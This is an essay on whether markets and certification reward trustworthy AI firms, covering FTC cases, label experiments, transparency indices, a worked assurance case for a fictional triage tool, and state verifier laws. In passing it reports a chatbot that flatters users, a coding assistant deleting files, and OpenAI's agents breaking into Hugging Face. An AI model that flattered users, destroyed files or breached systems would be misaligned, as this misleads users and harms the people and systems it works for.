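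Economic theory suggests that firms will disclose their results if they can prove them and disclosure is free. In Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the firm with the best figure publishes it. Buyers conclude that the remaining firms are worse on average, which gives the next best firm a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst firm is silent. For AI, both conditions often fail, because buyers can't verify the figures and publishing them carries a legal risk. Buyers may also not notice that a figure is missing. A large buyer can partly correct for this by asking every bidder the same question and scoring a blank as the worst answer.

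#### Missing outcome data

A developer often doesn't have the evidence it needs to show that its product is better. A company that sells hiring software may see the scores its software gave, while the employer knows whom it hired and how well they did the job. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents from and about 13 organisations. It found that developers who host their own models can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. But the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

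Usage records also don't include outcomes. A developer can see that a student asked for help with fractions, but not whether she passed the exam. If customers download a model and run it themselves, the developer may not even see the questions. It can require customers by contract to report results, but they have little reason to report that they used the system badly, and may have good privacy reasons not to share their records.

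#### Invisible successes

Customers don't see the faults a company fixes before release, so a careful company can look the same to them as a careless rival that was lucky. When harm is rare, telling care from luck often requires a larger sample than anyone can collect. A company could publish how many dangerous answers its safety filter blocked last month, but a count of 10,000 could mean an excellent filter or a model that produces far too many dangerous answers. The figure would mean more if an outsider ran the same requests through a rival's product and counted the dangerous answers that reached the user.

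#### Investors who can't assess the risk

Investors can question a company at length before they put money into it, so they might be expected to judge it better than ordinary customers do. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) covers 56 venture capital investors who responded between September 2025 and February 2026. Seventy-three per cent thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83 per cent of those with more than five years' experience.

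Few of the venture capitalists surveyed could act on their belief that responsible AI is good business. In ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, the survey's research lead reports that only 14 per cent, about eight people, rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good. Just 27 per cent felt they had enough in-house expertise, compared with 74 per cent who were confident about environmental, social and governance matters generally. Fewer than half included responsible AI in their checks before investing (UK Private Capital, 2026).

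The survey's organisers promote responsible investing, and Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* explains that they distributed the survey through two of their own investor networks. The 73 per cent is therefore probably higher than it would be among all venture investors. The 14 per cent is more informative, because people in these networks should be better prepared than most. The survey didn't measure whether responsible firms earn more.

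### The legal risk of a specific claim

American advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, applies this rule to AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was 53 per cent accurate on general text, barely better than chance. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. It also accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

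States can bring such cases too. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its software almost never invented something dangerous. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. If it advertises such figures in future, it must either explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. To support the original figure with 95 per cent confidence, somebody would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

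General statements of principle are legally much safer than factual claims. Shareholders of Hewlett-Packard sued over its published code of ethics after its chief executive resigned for breaking the company's standards. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled against them because such a code expresses aspirations, which can't be true or false in the same way. In 2019, another appeals court took a similar view of the insurer Cigna's general statements about its compliance efforts. Under these rulings, a company takes little legal risk by writing "we are committed to responsible AI". But both cases were about misleading investors, and a court might treat a promise to a customer differently.

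Some claims about process are specific enough to check. In 2014, the FTC charged TRUSTe with telling the public that it rechecked certified websites every year, when in more than 1,000 cases it hadn't. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. A company that says an independent reviewer approves every release is also making a factual claim, and may have to prove it.

The law therefore favours vague claims over specific ones, and many of the vague ones are about process. This plausibly discourages firms from publishing results, since a cautious lawyer would rather approve "we test for bias" than "our error rates differ by less than one percentage point between groups". But nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and the FTC's cases show that some firms find large numbers useful enough in advertising to publish them anyway.

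Enforcement also helps careful firms. A penalty for unsupported figures raises the cost of a false claim without adding much to the cost of a true one, as Spence's condition requires. Penalties of a few hundred thousand dollars or none do little to deter a large company. Stronger penalties would make published figures more believable, though firms unsure of their evidence would publish fewer.

Lawmakers could also act against vague claims. Under a directive that EU countries had to apply from 27 September 2026, a company may not call a product "environmentally friendly" unless it can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance, but there is no equivalent rule for "responsible AI".

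### Whether labels change what people choose

Even a strict certificate has little commercial use if buyers ignore it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments most favourable to labels. In the largest, 846 people, mostly in Britain, read about fictional AI systems that evaluated job applications or recommended music. Some saw a label stating that experts had checked the system against European criteria for trustworthy AI. They rated their intention to use the system at 4.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.40 among people who saw no label. The effect was about the same for job applications as for music.

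People who had seen a labelled system were also less willing to use an unlabelled one, with an average rating of 3.03 compared with 3.32. Akerlof's model predicts something similar, because once good systems carry a certificate, buyers have reason to suspect the rest. This could hurt a small firm that has a good system but can't afford the certificate.

But the participants in these experiments did not use or buy anything. The unlabelled systems also came with a statement that they had not received a certificate, which an ordinary product page would be unlikely to include. Participants could not tell whether the label was deserved, so an undeserved one would have had the same effect.

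Other studies found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. A new certifier would therefore have to build its own reputation before its label could do much to improve a firm's.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, compared a certificate for process with proof of how a system behaves. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest. One group read that the German certifier TÜV had checked that the AI adviser followed appropriate processes, but that this didn't ensure it worked correctly. A second group read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the AI adviser worked correctly. A third group had an AI adviser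 with no assurance, and a fourth had a human adviser.

| | Average amount invested |
|---|---|
| **AI adviser, no assurance** | €51,673 |
| **AI adviser, certified process** | €54,454 |
| **AI adviser, mathematical proof** | €56,020 |
| **Certified human adviser** | €59,696 |

The differences between the three AI groups, including those in their ratings of trust, could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the money was imaginary. Still, the study gives firms little reason to expect that ordinary customers will reward proof of correct behaviour more than a certificate for paperwork.

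People's trust did change when they learned afterwards whether the investment had made or lost money. Customers may therefore care more about outcomes than about either kind of assurance. But the result of one investment depends heavily on the market, so it is poor evidence of the adviser's quality.

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 participants could earn 20 coins from a standard set of products or 35 from a set personalised by an AI system, with every 50 coins paid out as a dollar. Those who used the AI risked losing 30 coins later, in most groups because their data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. When participants knew the risk was 30 per cent, about half used the AI, whether or not their privacy was at stake. When they knew only that the risk lay between 10 and 50 per cent, 34 per cent of those sharing sensitive data used it, compared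 with 56 per cent of those who faced a random surcharge instead of a leak. A careful firm can therefore lose customers because those customers don't know how large the risk is.

Participants then bid for a label that would reliably identify a safe system in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins to someone who cared only about money, because that was the most they could gain from personalisation. On average, people who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins and people who had not used it bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues see this as strong demand for transparency.

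The bids are weaker evidence than they first appear. They could range from 0 to 30 coins, so someone who had no idea what to offer and chose the middle would have bid 15. Participants facing the random surcharge bid similar amounts to avoid it, although no privacy was at stake, so the bids may mostly reflect a dislike of uncertainty. The label was also perfectly accurate by design, and participants knew it. The experiment therefore suggests that people would pay for a label that works, but it did not test whether they could recognise one.

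Negative labels also seem to do little to change behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Warning people about this slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot and their stated willingness to return to it, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

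Consumer labels alone are therefore unlikely to make better firms profitable. Companies and public authorities that buy software for thousands of people are a more promising audience, because they have the resources to find out what a certificate covers.

### What AI developers disclose

Leading developers do not seem to compete to be open, which suggests that the market does not reward openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, gives developers up to 100 points for publishing information about their flagship models and their own practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

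The fall is partly due to a change in the test. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. Other signs of declining openness don't depend on that change. Only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used to train its model, but it did not do so in 2025.

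Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have no incentive to stand out. One would expect this if being much more open than a rival had drawbacks and attracted few customers. Alternatively, large companies with similar lawyers and secrets may simply reach similar decisions.

Developers were least open about areas such as training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effect. They usually published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model may do well on questions that were in its training data. Buyers can therefore find plenty of output evidence but have trouble judging it, and they will find very little outcome evidence.

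Buyers also can't use the index to determine which model is better. A company earns points for publishing information even if that information is alarming, so a high score shows only that buyers have more to examine.

### The case that the market already rewards better firms

IBM's high score is evidence against the view that disclosure is too dangerous for a serious company. The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers can ask detailed questions and refuse to buy without answers, so this pattern fits the view that they already reward openness. This evidence is weak because the index included only four companies that sell mainly to businesses, and they differ from the others in many ways.

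Data security offers a better precedent. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how large American companies began to require suppliers to provide SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor assesses how a supplier protects customers' data. The practice spread without a law requiring it. ImpactAlpha reports that large customers are now making responsible AI a sales requirement in the same way, though it gives no figures on contracts won or lost.

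SOC 2 reports mostly concern a supplier's controls, so they are evidence of process. If AI buyers rely on similar reports, they will reward firms with good controls, and a firm with better results for the people affected may gain nothing. To reward better results, buyers would have to request error rates from actual use and give them weight in their decisions.

Reputation works best when customers buy repeatedly, notice failures and know whom to blame. If a company's coding assistant deletes files, the company and its other customers will hear about it within hours. Reputation works much less well for hiring tools, because the rejected applicants aren't the customers.

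Insurance could reward careful firms even where customers can't judge them, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Since 2018, the German insurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI that underperforms, and it examines a system before insuring it. If a careful firm gets cheaper cover, it has a signal that a careless firm can't easily get. However, insurers set prices from past claims, and they have few for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. If an insurer applies the exclusion to every customer, a careful firm is treated the same as a careless one. A firm that wants credit for its care could ask insurers what evidence would persuade them to remove the exclusion, and show their answer to its customers.

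## Combining process and outcome evidence, and proposals to certify the result

The evidence that would persuade an insurer, or anybody else, depends on what the firm claims. The table covers five common kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Main evidence | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent, measurable harm** | A benefits chatbot gives wrong advice in under 2 per cent of its answers | Outcome: the error rate in a random sample of real conversations | Process: who drew the sample, and how staff correct errors |
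| **Rare catastrophe** | A model will not help anybody make a biological weapon | Output and process: determined attempts by outsiders to get past the safeguards; records of who can stop a release | Outcome: reports of near misses |
| **Fairness to a group** | A hiring tool does not disadvantage disabled applicants | Outcome: selection and error rates for the group, with the number of people in it | Process: who chose the measure of fairness, and whether they chose it before seeing the results |
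| **Benefit to users** | An AI tutor raises exam marks | Outcome: a randomised trial against what students would otherwise get | Process: an analysis plan dated before the trial; a log of software versions |
| **A duty to hear complaints** | Anyone refused a benefit can appeal to a person | Process: the notices people received; records of appeals and replies | Outcome: the share of appeals that succeed |

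A clean record is weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, just as Waymo's 127 million miles are too few to establish how often its cars kill people. For complaints, the procedure is itself what the agency promised, but an agency that rejects every appeal probably isn't considering them fairly.

Claims about fairness need separate figures for each group. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, warn that overall accuracy can hide differences between groups. Suppose accuracy is 90 per cent for all patients, and a new tool raises it to 93.5 per cent for nine-tenths of them but lowers it to 80 per cent for the rest. Overall accuracy rises to about 92 per cent, so a firm that reports only this figure will describe the change as an improvement.

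### How an assurance case works

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to its supporting evidence. The author breaks the main claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, gives the evidence for each, explains why that evidence is sufficient, and lists the remaining doubts. Engineers wrote assurance cases long before anyone applied them to AI. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

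The format suits AI because outcome evidence always comes from past use, often in a different setting. A trial may show that a tool helped patients at three hospitals last year. A fourth hospital needs process evidence to know whether it is installing the same version, whether its staff will use the tool the same way, and whether anyone would notice if the tool stopped working.

#### An example: a hospital triage tool

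Suppose a hospital wants to use software that suggests how urgently each emergency patient needs a doctor. A nurse sees the suggestion and makes the decision. The hospital and all the figures are made up.

The main claim is that nurses at this hospital who use version 4 of the tool will underrate the urgency of fewer seriously ill adults than nurses who don't. "Seriously ill" means needing intensive care or emergency surgery within 24 hours.

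| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool helps nurses** | Outcome: in a randomised trial at three other hospitals, nurses underrated 120 of 2,000 seriously ill patients with the tool and 160 of 2,000 without it | The trial did not measure deaths |
| **The trial's result applies here** | Process: installation records show version 4, and all triage nurses took the same training as in the trial. Output: the tool was about as accurate on this hospital's past cases as on the trial hospitals' | Past cases do not show how nurses will react to the suggestions |
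| **No group of patients is worse off** | Outcome: the trial's results by age, sex and need for an interpreter | Only 90 seriously ill patients in the tool group needed an interpreter |
| **A software failure will not leave a patient waiting** | Process: nurses can always raise a rating. Output: staff coped in four drills with the tool switched off | Nobody has tested a failure in which the tool keeps running but rates everyone too low |
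| **The hospital will notice if the tool gets worse** | Process: a named doctor reviews every underrated case each month and can switch the tool off | The reviews began only six months ago |

The trial supports the first sub-claim well. Nurses underrated 6 per cent of seriously ill patients with the tool and 8 per cent without it, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

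The third sub-claim is much weaker. Nurses with the tool underrated nine of the 90 patients who needed an interpreter, or 10 per cent, but with so few patients the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent. Maghool and Ceravolo give triage as an example of a task where a model trained on biased data may push marginalised groups down the queue. The hospital should not claim that the tool is fair to patients who need an interpreter. Until it has more data, it could limit the claim to patients who don't need one and have nurses rate the others without the tool.

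The case should also specify in advance what would make the hospital withdraw the claim:

- Nurses underrate more than 40 seriously ill patients in any quarter.
- The vendor changes the model, and nobody repeats the test on the hospital's past cases.
- New data show that nurses underrate patients in some group more often with the tool than without it.
- The doctor in charge of the reviews leaves, and the hospital does not name a successor within a month.

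The limit of 40 is a compromise, because a lower limit would catch a rise in the rate sooner but cause more false alarms. If the hospital sees 500 seriously ill adults a quarter and nurses underrate 6 per cent of them, the expected count is 30, and chance alone would push it above 40 about once in nine years. If the rate rose to 10 per cent, the first quarter's count would exceed 40 more than nine times out of ten. But if the rate only went back up to 8 per cent, so that the tool no longer helped, the hospital would need about a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it.

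#### When the case is only paperwork

A company can write an assurance case as carelessly as a policy. In 2005 the manufacturer of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, completed a safety case for the fleet. The next year a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the manufacturer had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They missed the danger that killed the crew because they had set out to document the aircraft's safety.

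A buyer can guard against this by paying someone to find flaws in the case. For the triage tool, that person might look for seriously ill patients who went home before seeing a doctor and so are missing from the trial's figures. A list of known gaps is a good sign, since an author who lists none probably hasn't looked for any.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

An assurance case is usually the work of the firm that makes the claim. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a method for outsiders who examine an AI system. They call it "assurance" in the accountants' sense of a review that covers how an organisation produces its results as well as the results themselves. It has four parts:

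- a chart of responsibilities for six groups, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects, at seven stages from the decision to build it to monitoring in use
- interview questions for each group
- a scoring grid with four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", which rates process and outcome separately
- a template for a report with an overall grade and recommendations

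One of the four possible grades means that the assessor did not have enough access to judge. This is a good idea because readers can then see from the grade that a company has withheld its records.

"Outcome" has a broader meaning in the grid than in the term "outcome evidence". For example, one outcome score depends on whether the system fits the organisation's business model. Assessors are supposed to judge outcomes from data, models and experimental results, which are mostly output evidence. A system could therefore get a high grade without anyone measuring its effects on people.

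#### What the trial found

The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which the agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second.

The company had built the document tagger largely because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The team had not adequately consulted the intended users. One designer said they were "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed the tagger. At the housing agency, a user of the tool wanted to know its later effects but had no way to find out. Staff turnover was a problem in both projects because the people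 who had made early decisions were no longer there to explain them.

Kim and colleagues also showed the framework to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Three were from financial services, two from a car company and one from a non-profit. Most found it comprehensive and thought that professionals could learn it easily. They disagreed about how often assessors would make mistakes. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

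The interviews uncovered real faults, but the trial tested only half of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, and they interviewed nobody from the communities affected. They recruited the experts through professional contacts, and the experts judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation. The research received funding from NIST and from PwC, which sells assurance services.

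Kim and colleagues leave open whether better process causes better outcomes, and they have not yet shown that the framework itself improves AI systems. To test the framework, they would want a randomised study lasting years, in which some organisations used it and others didn't. Until somebody does that study, a good grade is mainly process evidence.

Their most practical suggestion is that an organisation that can afford only one outside assessment may get the most from it before development starts, when it is still deciding what problem to solve. No outcome evidence exists at that stage, but an assessor could have saved the company the whole cost of building the document tagger by asking its future users whether they wanted it.

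### The Digital Trust Council's proposal

An assessment of this kind ends in a report, which a buyer has to read and understand. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, whose paper the Digital Trust Council published, want a certificate that buyers can use without doing so. They set five requirements for it:

1. It should produce standardised results, so that buyers can rank systems by trustworthiness.
2. It should evaluate systems in use, together with the people and procedures around them, rather than models alone.
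3. It should measure benefits as well as risks.
4. An institution with no conflict of interest with the AI industry should do the evaluation.
5. It should turn technical results into a signal that companies can compete on.

The certificate would be the top layer of three. Law would set the minimum requirements, standards would turn them into technical specifications, and certifiers would check systems against the standards. A firm seeking the lowest tier of certificate would mostly submit evidence that responsible firms already have, such as safety tests, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require progressively stronger evidence of good outcomes.

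The tiers make the scheme affordable but also weaken it. Most of the evidence for the lowest tier is about process and outputs, so a firm could earn a certificate for "trustworthy AI" without showing that its system benefits anybody. The tier would have to be as prominent as the certificate, or firms in the lowest tier would benefit from the reputation of those in the highest.

The first two requirements are also hard to combine. Hospitals differ in their patients and staff, so if two triage tools are used at different hospitals, the better tool may have the worse results. The updated Epic sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different health systems. Certifiers could adjust for some of these differences or test both tools at the same hospitals, but either would cost much more than comparing scores on a benchmark.

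Papakonstantinou and colleagues do not endorse a particular certification scheme or say who would choose and pay the certifiers. They also do not say whether the Council would run a scheme, but it might, since its founder leads an effort to develop such certifications.

### Medicine, LEED and SOC 2 as models

Papakonstantinou and colleagues borrow medicine's ranking of evidence, which runs from expert opinion at the bottom to randomised trials and reviews of many trials at the top. They follow LEED, an American rating system for green buildings, in using tiers that non-experts can understand. They also take from SOC 2, the auditors' report on how a supplier protects data, the idea that customers can spread a voluntary check.

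#### Medicine

Medicine offers the best support for assessing benefit as well as harm. Before 1962, American drug makers had to show regulators that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress then required proof of effectiveness, and the Food and Drug Administration reviewed the drugs already on sale that had been checked only for safety. By 1984 it had judged nearly a third of them ineffective, about 1,050 of some 3,400 products.

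But drug makers ran trials because the law required them before a product could be sold. The history of medicine is therefore weak evidence of whether AI firms would pay for trials to reach a higher tier of a voluntary scheme.

#### LEED

LEED awards points for energy, water, materials and other features, and the total determines which of four levels a building reaches. Much of the energy score for a new building has traditionally come from a computer simulation of how much energy it is expected to use. Such a simulation is closer to output evidence than to outcome evidence.

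Guy Newsham and colleagues checked the simulations against measured energy use in *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy? Yes, but…* (2009), matching 100 certified buildings with similar conventional ones. On average, the certified buildings used 18 to 39 per cent less energy per unit of floor area, depending on the comparison. But 28 to 35 per cent of them used more than their conventional counterparts, and the level of certification had little connection with measured energy use. John Scofield reanalysed the data, also counting the energy lost in generating and delivering electricity, and found no significant saving on average.

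These buildings date from LEED's early years, and LEED now also has a rating for existing buildings that draws on measured performance. The results still undermine the idea that tiers alone give buyers useful information, because a buyer who paid extra for a higher tier had little reason to expect lower energy bills.

A points system also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Excellent insulation may acceptably offset a building's poor water efficiency, but it would be wrong to let good documentation offset discrimination by a hiring tool. LEED partly addresses this by setting prerequisites that every building must meet, and an AI certificate would need similar prerequisites covering serious harms.

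#### SOC 2

A SOC 2 auditor examines a supplier's controls, such as who can open customer files and how quickly staff remove a former employee's access. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The supplier chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether the report covers anything beyond security, such as privacy.

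None of this measures whether customers' data stayed safe. The supplier has to describe significant incidents in which its controls failed, but the auditor does not compare how often data is stolen from the supplier and from its competitors. Large customers made this check of controls almost compulsory, but they might not be able to do the same for a check of outcomes, which costs more and may produce results that the supplier would prefer to hide.

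### Objections to certification

#### Cost

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that leading developers already produce much of the evidence needed for certification, so certifiers mainly have to standardise and verify it. This is their answer to the possible objection that most firms lack the necessary measurements. They would raise the thresholds as methods improve.

This is a good answer for the lowest tier but less convincing for the higher ones, because the same paper says that no mature measures of benefit exist. Risk is also hard to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

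Checking advanced systems can also be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that developers charge for when people use their models. Certifying an ordinary hiring tool should cost far less, but a small firm could still struggle to pay for a trial large enough to show a benefit.

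#### Capture

OpenAI was the subject of that investigation and also covered much of its cost by paying for the tokens. Certifiers who depend on AI firms for money or access may become lenient. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for governance in the public interest, disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, independent oversight, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results.

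The consistency checks are the strongest of these safeguards because they resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the proposal leaves out the rest of the Gujarat system, in which auditors were randomly assigned and paid centrally.

#### Displacing the law

Some people prefer binding rules to voluntary certification, because rules have democratic authority and apply to firms that would never volunteer to be certified. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that law is more powerful but think it moves too slowly. They argue that certificates can help buyers in the meantime, and that certification adds to regulation instead of replacing it.

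Whether lawmakers keep control of the minimum standard depends on a certificate's legal effect. They keep it if the certificate only helps buyers choose. But if the certificate protects its holder from lawsuits or fines, a private certifier in effect decides how much care the law requires. This is most dangerous when firms can choose their certifier.

#### Buyers who don't care

Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that perhaps the most practical objection to certification is that many buyers choose by price, convenience, speed or brand, and a certificate would make no difference to them. The proposed answer is to build certification into purchasing rules, investors' checks, insurance prices and regulation.

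This is probably right, given how little consumer labels seem to change what people do. But it means powerful institutions must adopt the scheme first, and they have little reason to rely on a certificate with no record of predicting good results. A public purchaser could start building that record by requiring outcome data in a few contracts and publishing how certified and uncertified systems performed.

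### State schemes in the United States

Several American states have begun to give outside checkers of AI an official role. In July 2026, Illinois made annual third-party audits compulsory for major developers of the most advanced models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). On 9 September, California's governor signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent tests of the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House's version has no such rule, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

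Virginia and Connecticut acted earlier in 2026, and their measures are closer to the Council's idea of voluntary certification.

#### Virginia

Virginia has only ordered a study. The Senate bill as introduced would have let verifiers apply for a state licence, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The law that passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), instead requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for verifiers is feasible. The commission must consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a framework would cost the state. If it favours a framework, it must also examine licensing.

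The governor approved the House version on 8 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The commission's report was due by 1 November, but the commission does not appear to have published it by early December. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification, called Virginia the first state to advance the idea through legislation. That is accurate, although Virginia has no approved verifiers.

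#### Connecticut

Connecticut has gone further. Section 47 of the General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot programme that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers. Developers can ask one of them to check an AI model, but the act does not require them to.

The application rules combine process and outcome evidence. A would-be verifier must list the harms it wants to prevent, define an acceptable level of each risk, and propose measurable indicators of whether that level produces "beneficial outcomes". It must set a target for each indicator, give the data behind the target, and explain how it will keep checking whether models meet it. It must also describe its own audit methods, staff qualifications and rules on conflicts of interest.

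Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite the pilot as a way to assess whether AI systems meet objectives defined by the state, but under the act, each verifier proposes its own targets, which the department accepts or rejects along with the rest of the application. Two verifiers could therefore set different limits for the same harm, and a developer could choose the more lenient verifier. The act requires verifiers to have policies to ensure their independence but does not specify who pays them.

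The act mostly prevents certificates from displacing the law. A developer can use its verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for the harms the verification covers. The developer can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency, and loses the benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. These limits protect the public but give developers less reason to take part.

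A verifier can lose its approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious fault in the verifier's methods. This gives verifiers a reason to care about what happens after they issue a certificate, a reason SOC 2 auditors largely lack. A material change to a verified model, including a change in where or how people use it, also triggers the verifier's reassessment procedures.

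The department must evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, only 15 months after it takes effect. In that time, the department has to approve verifiers, the verifiers have to find willing developers, and the verified models have to be in use long enough to affect people. The evaluators may consider whether the programme met its targets for preventing harm, but they will probably know more about how many companies took part than about whether the programme made people safer.
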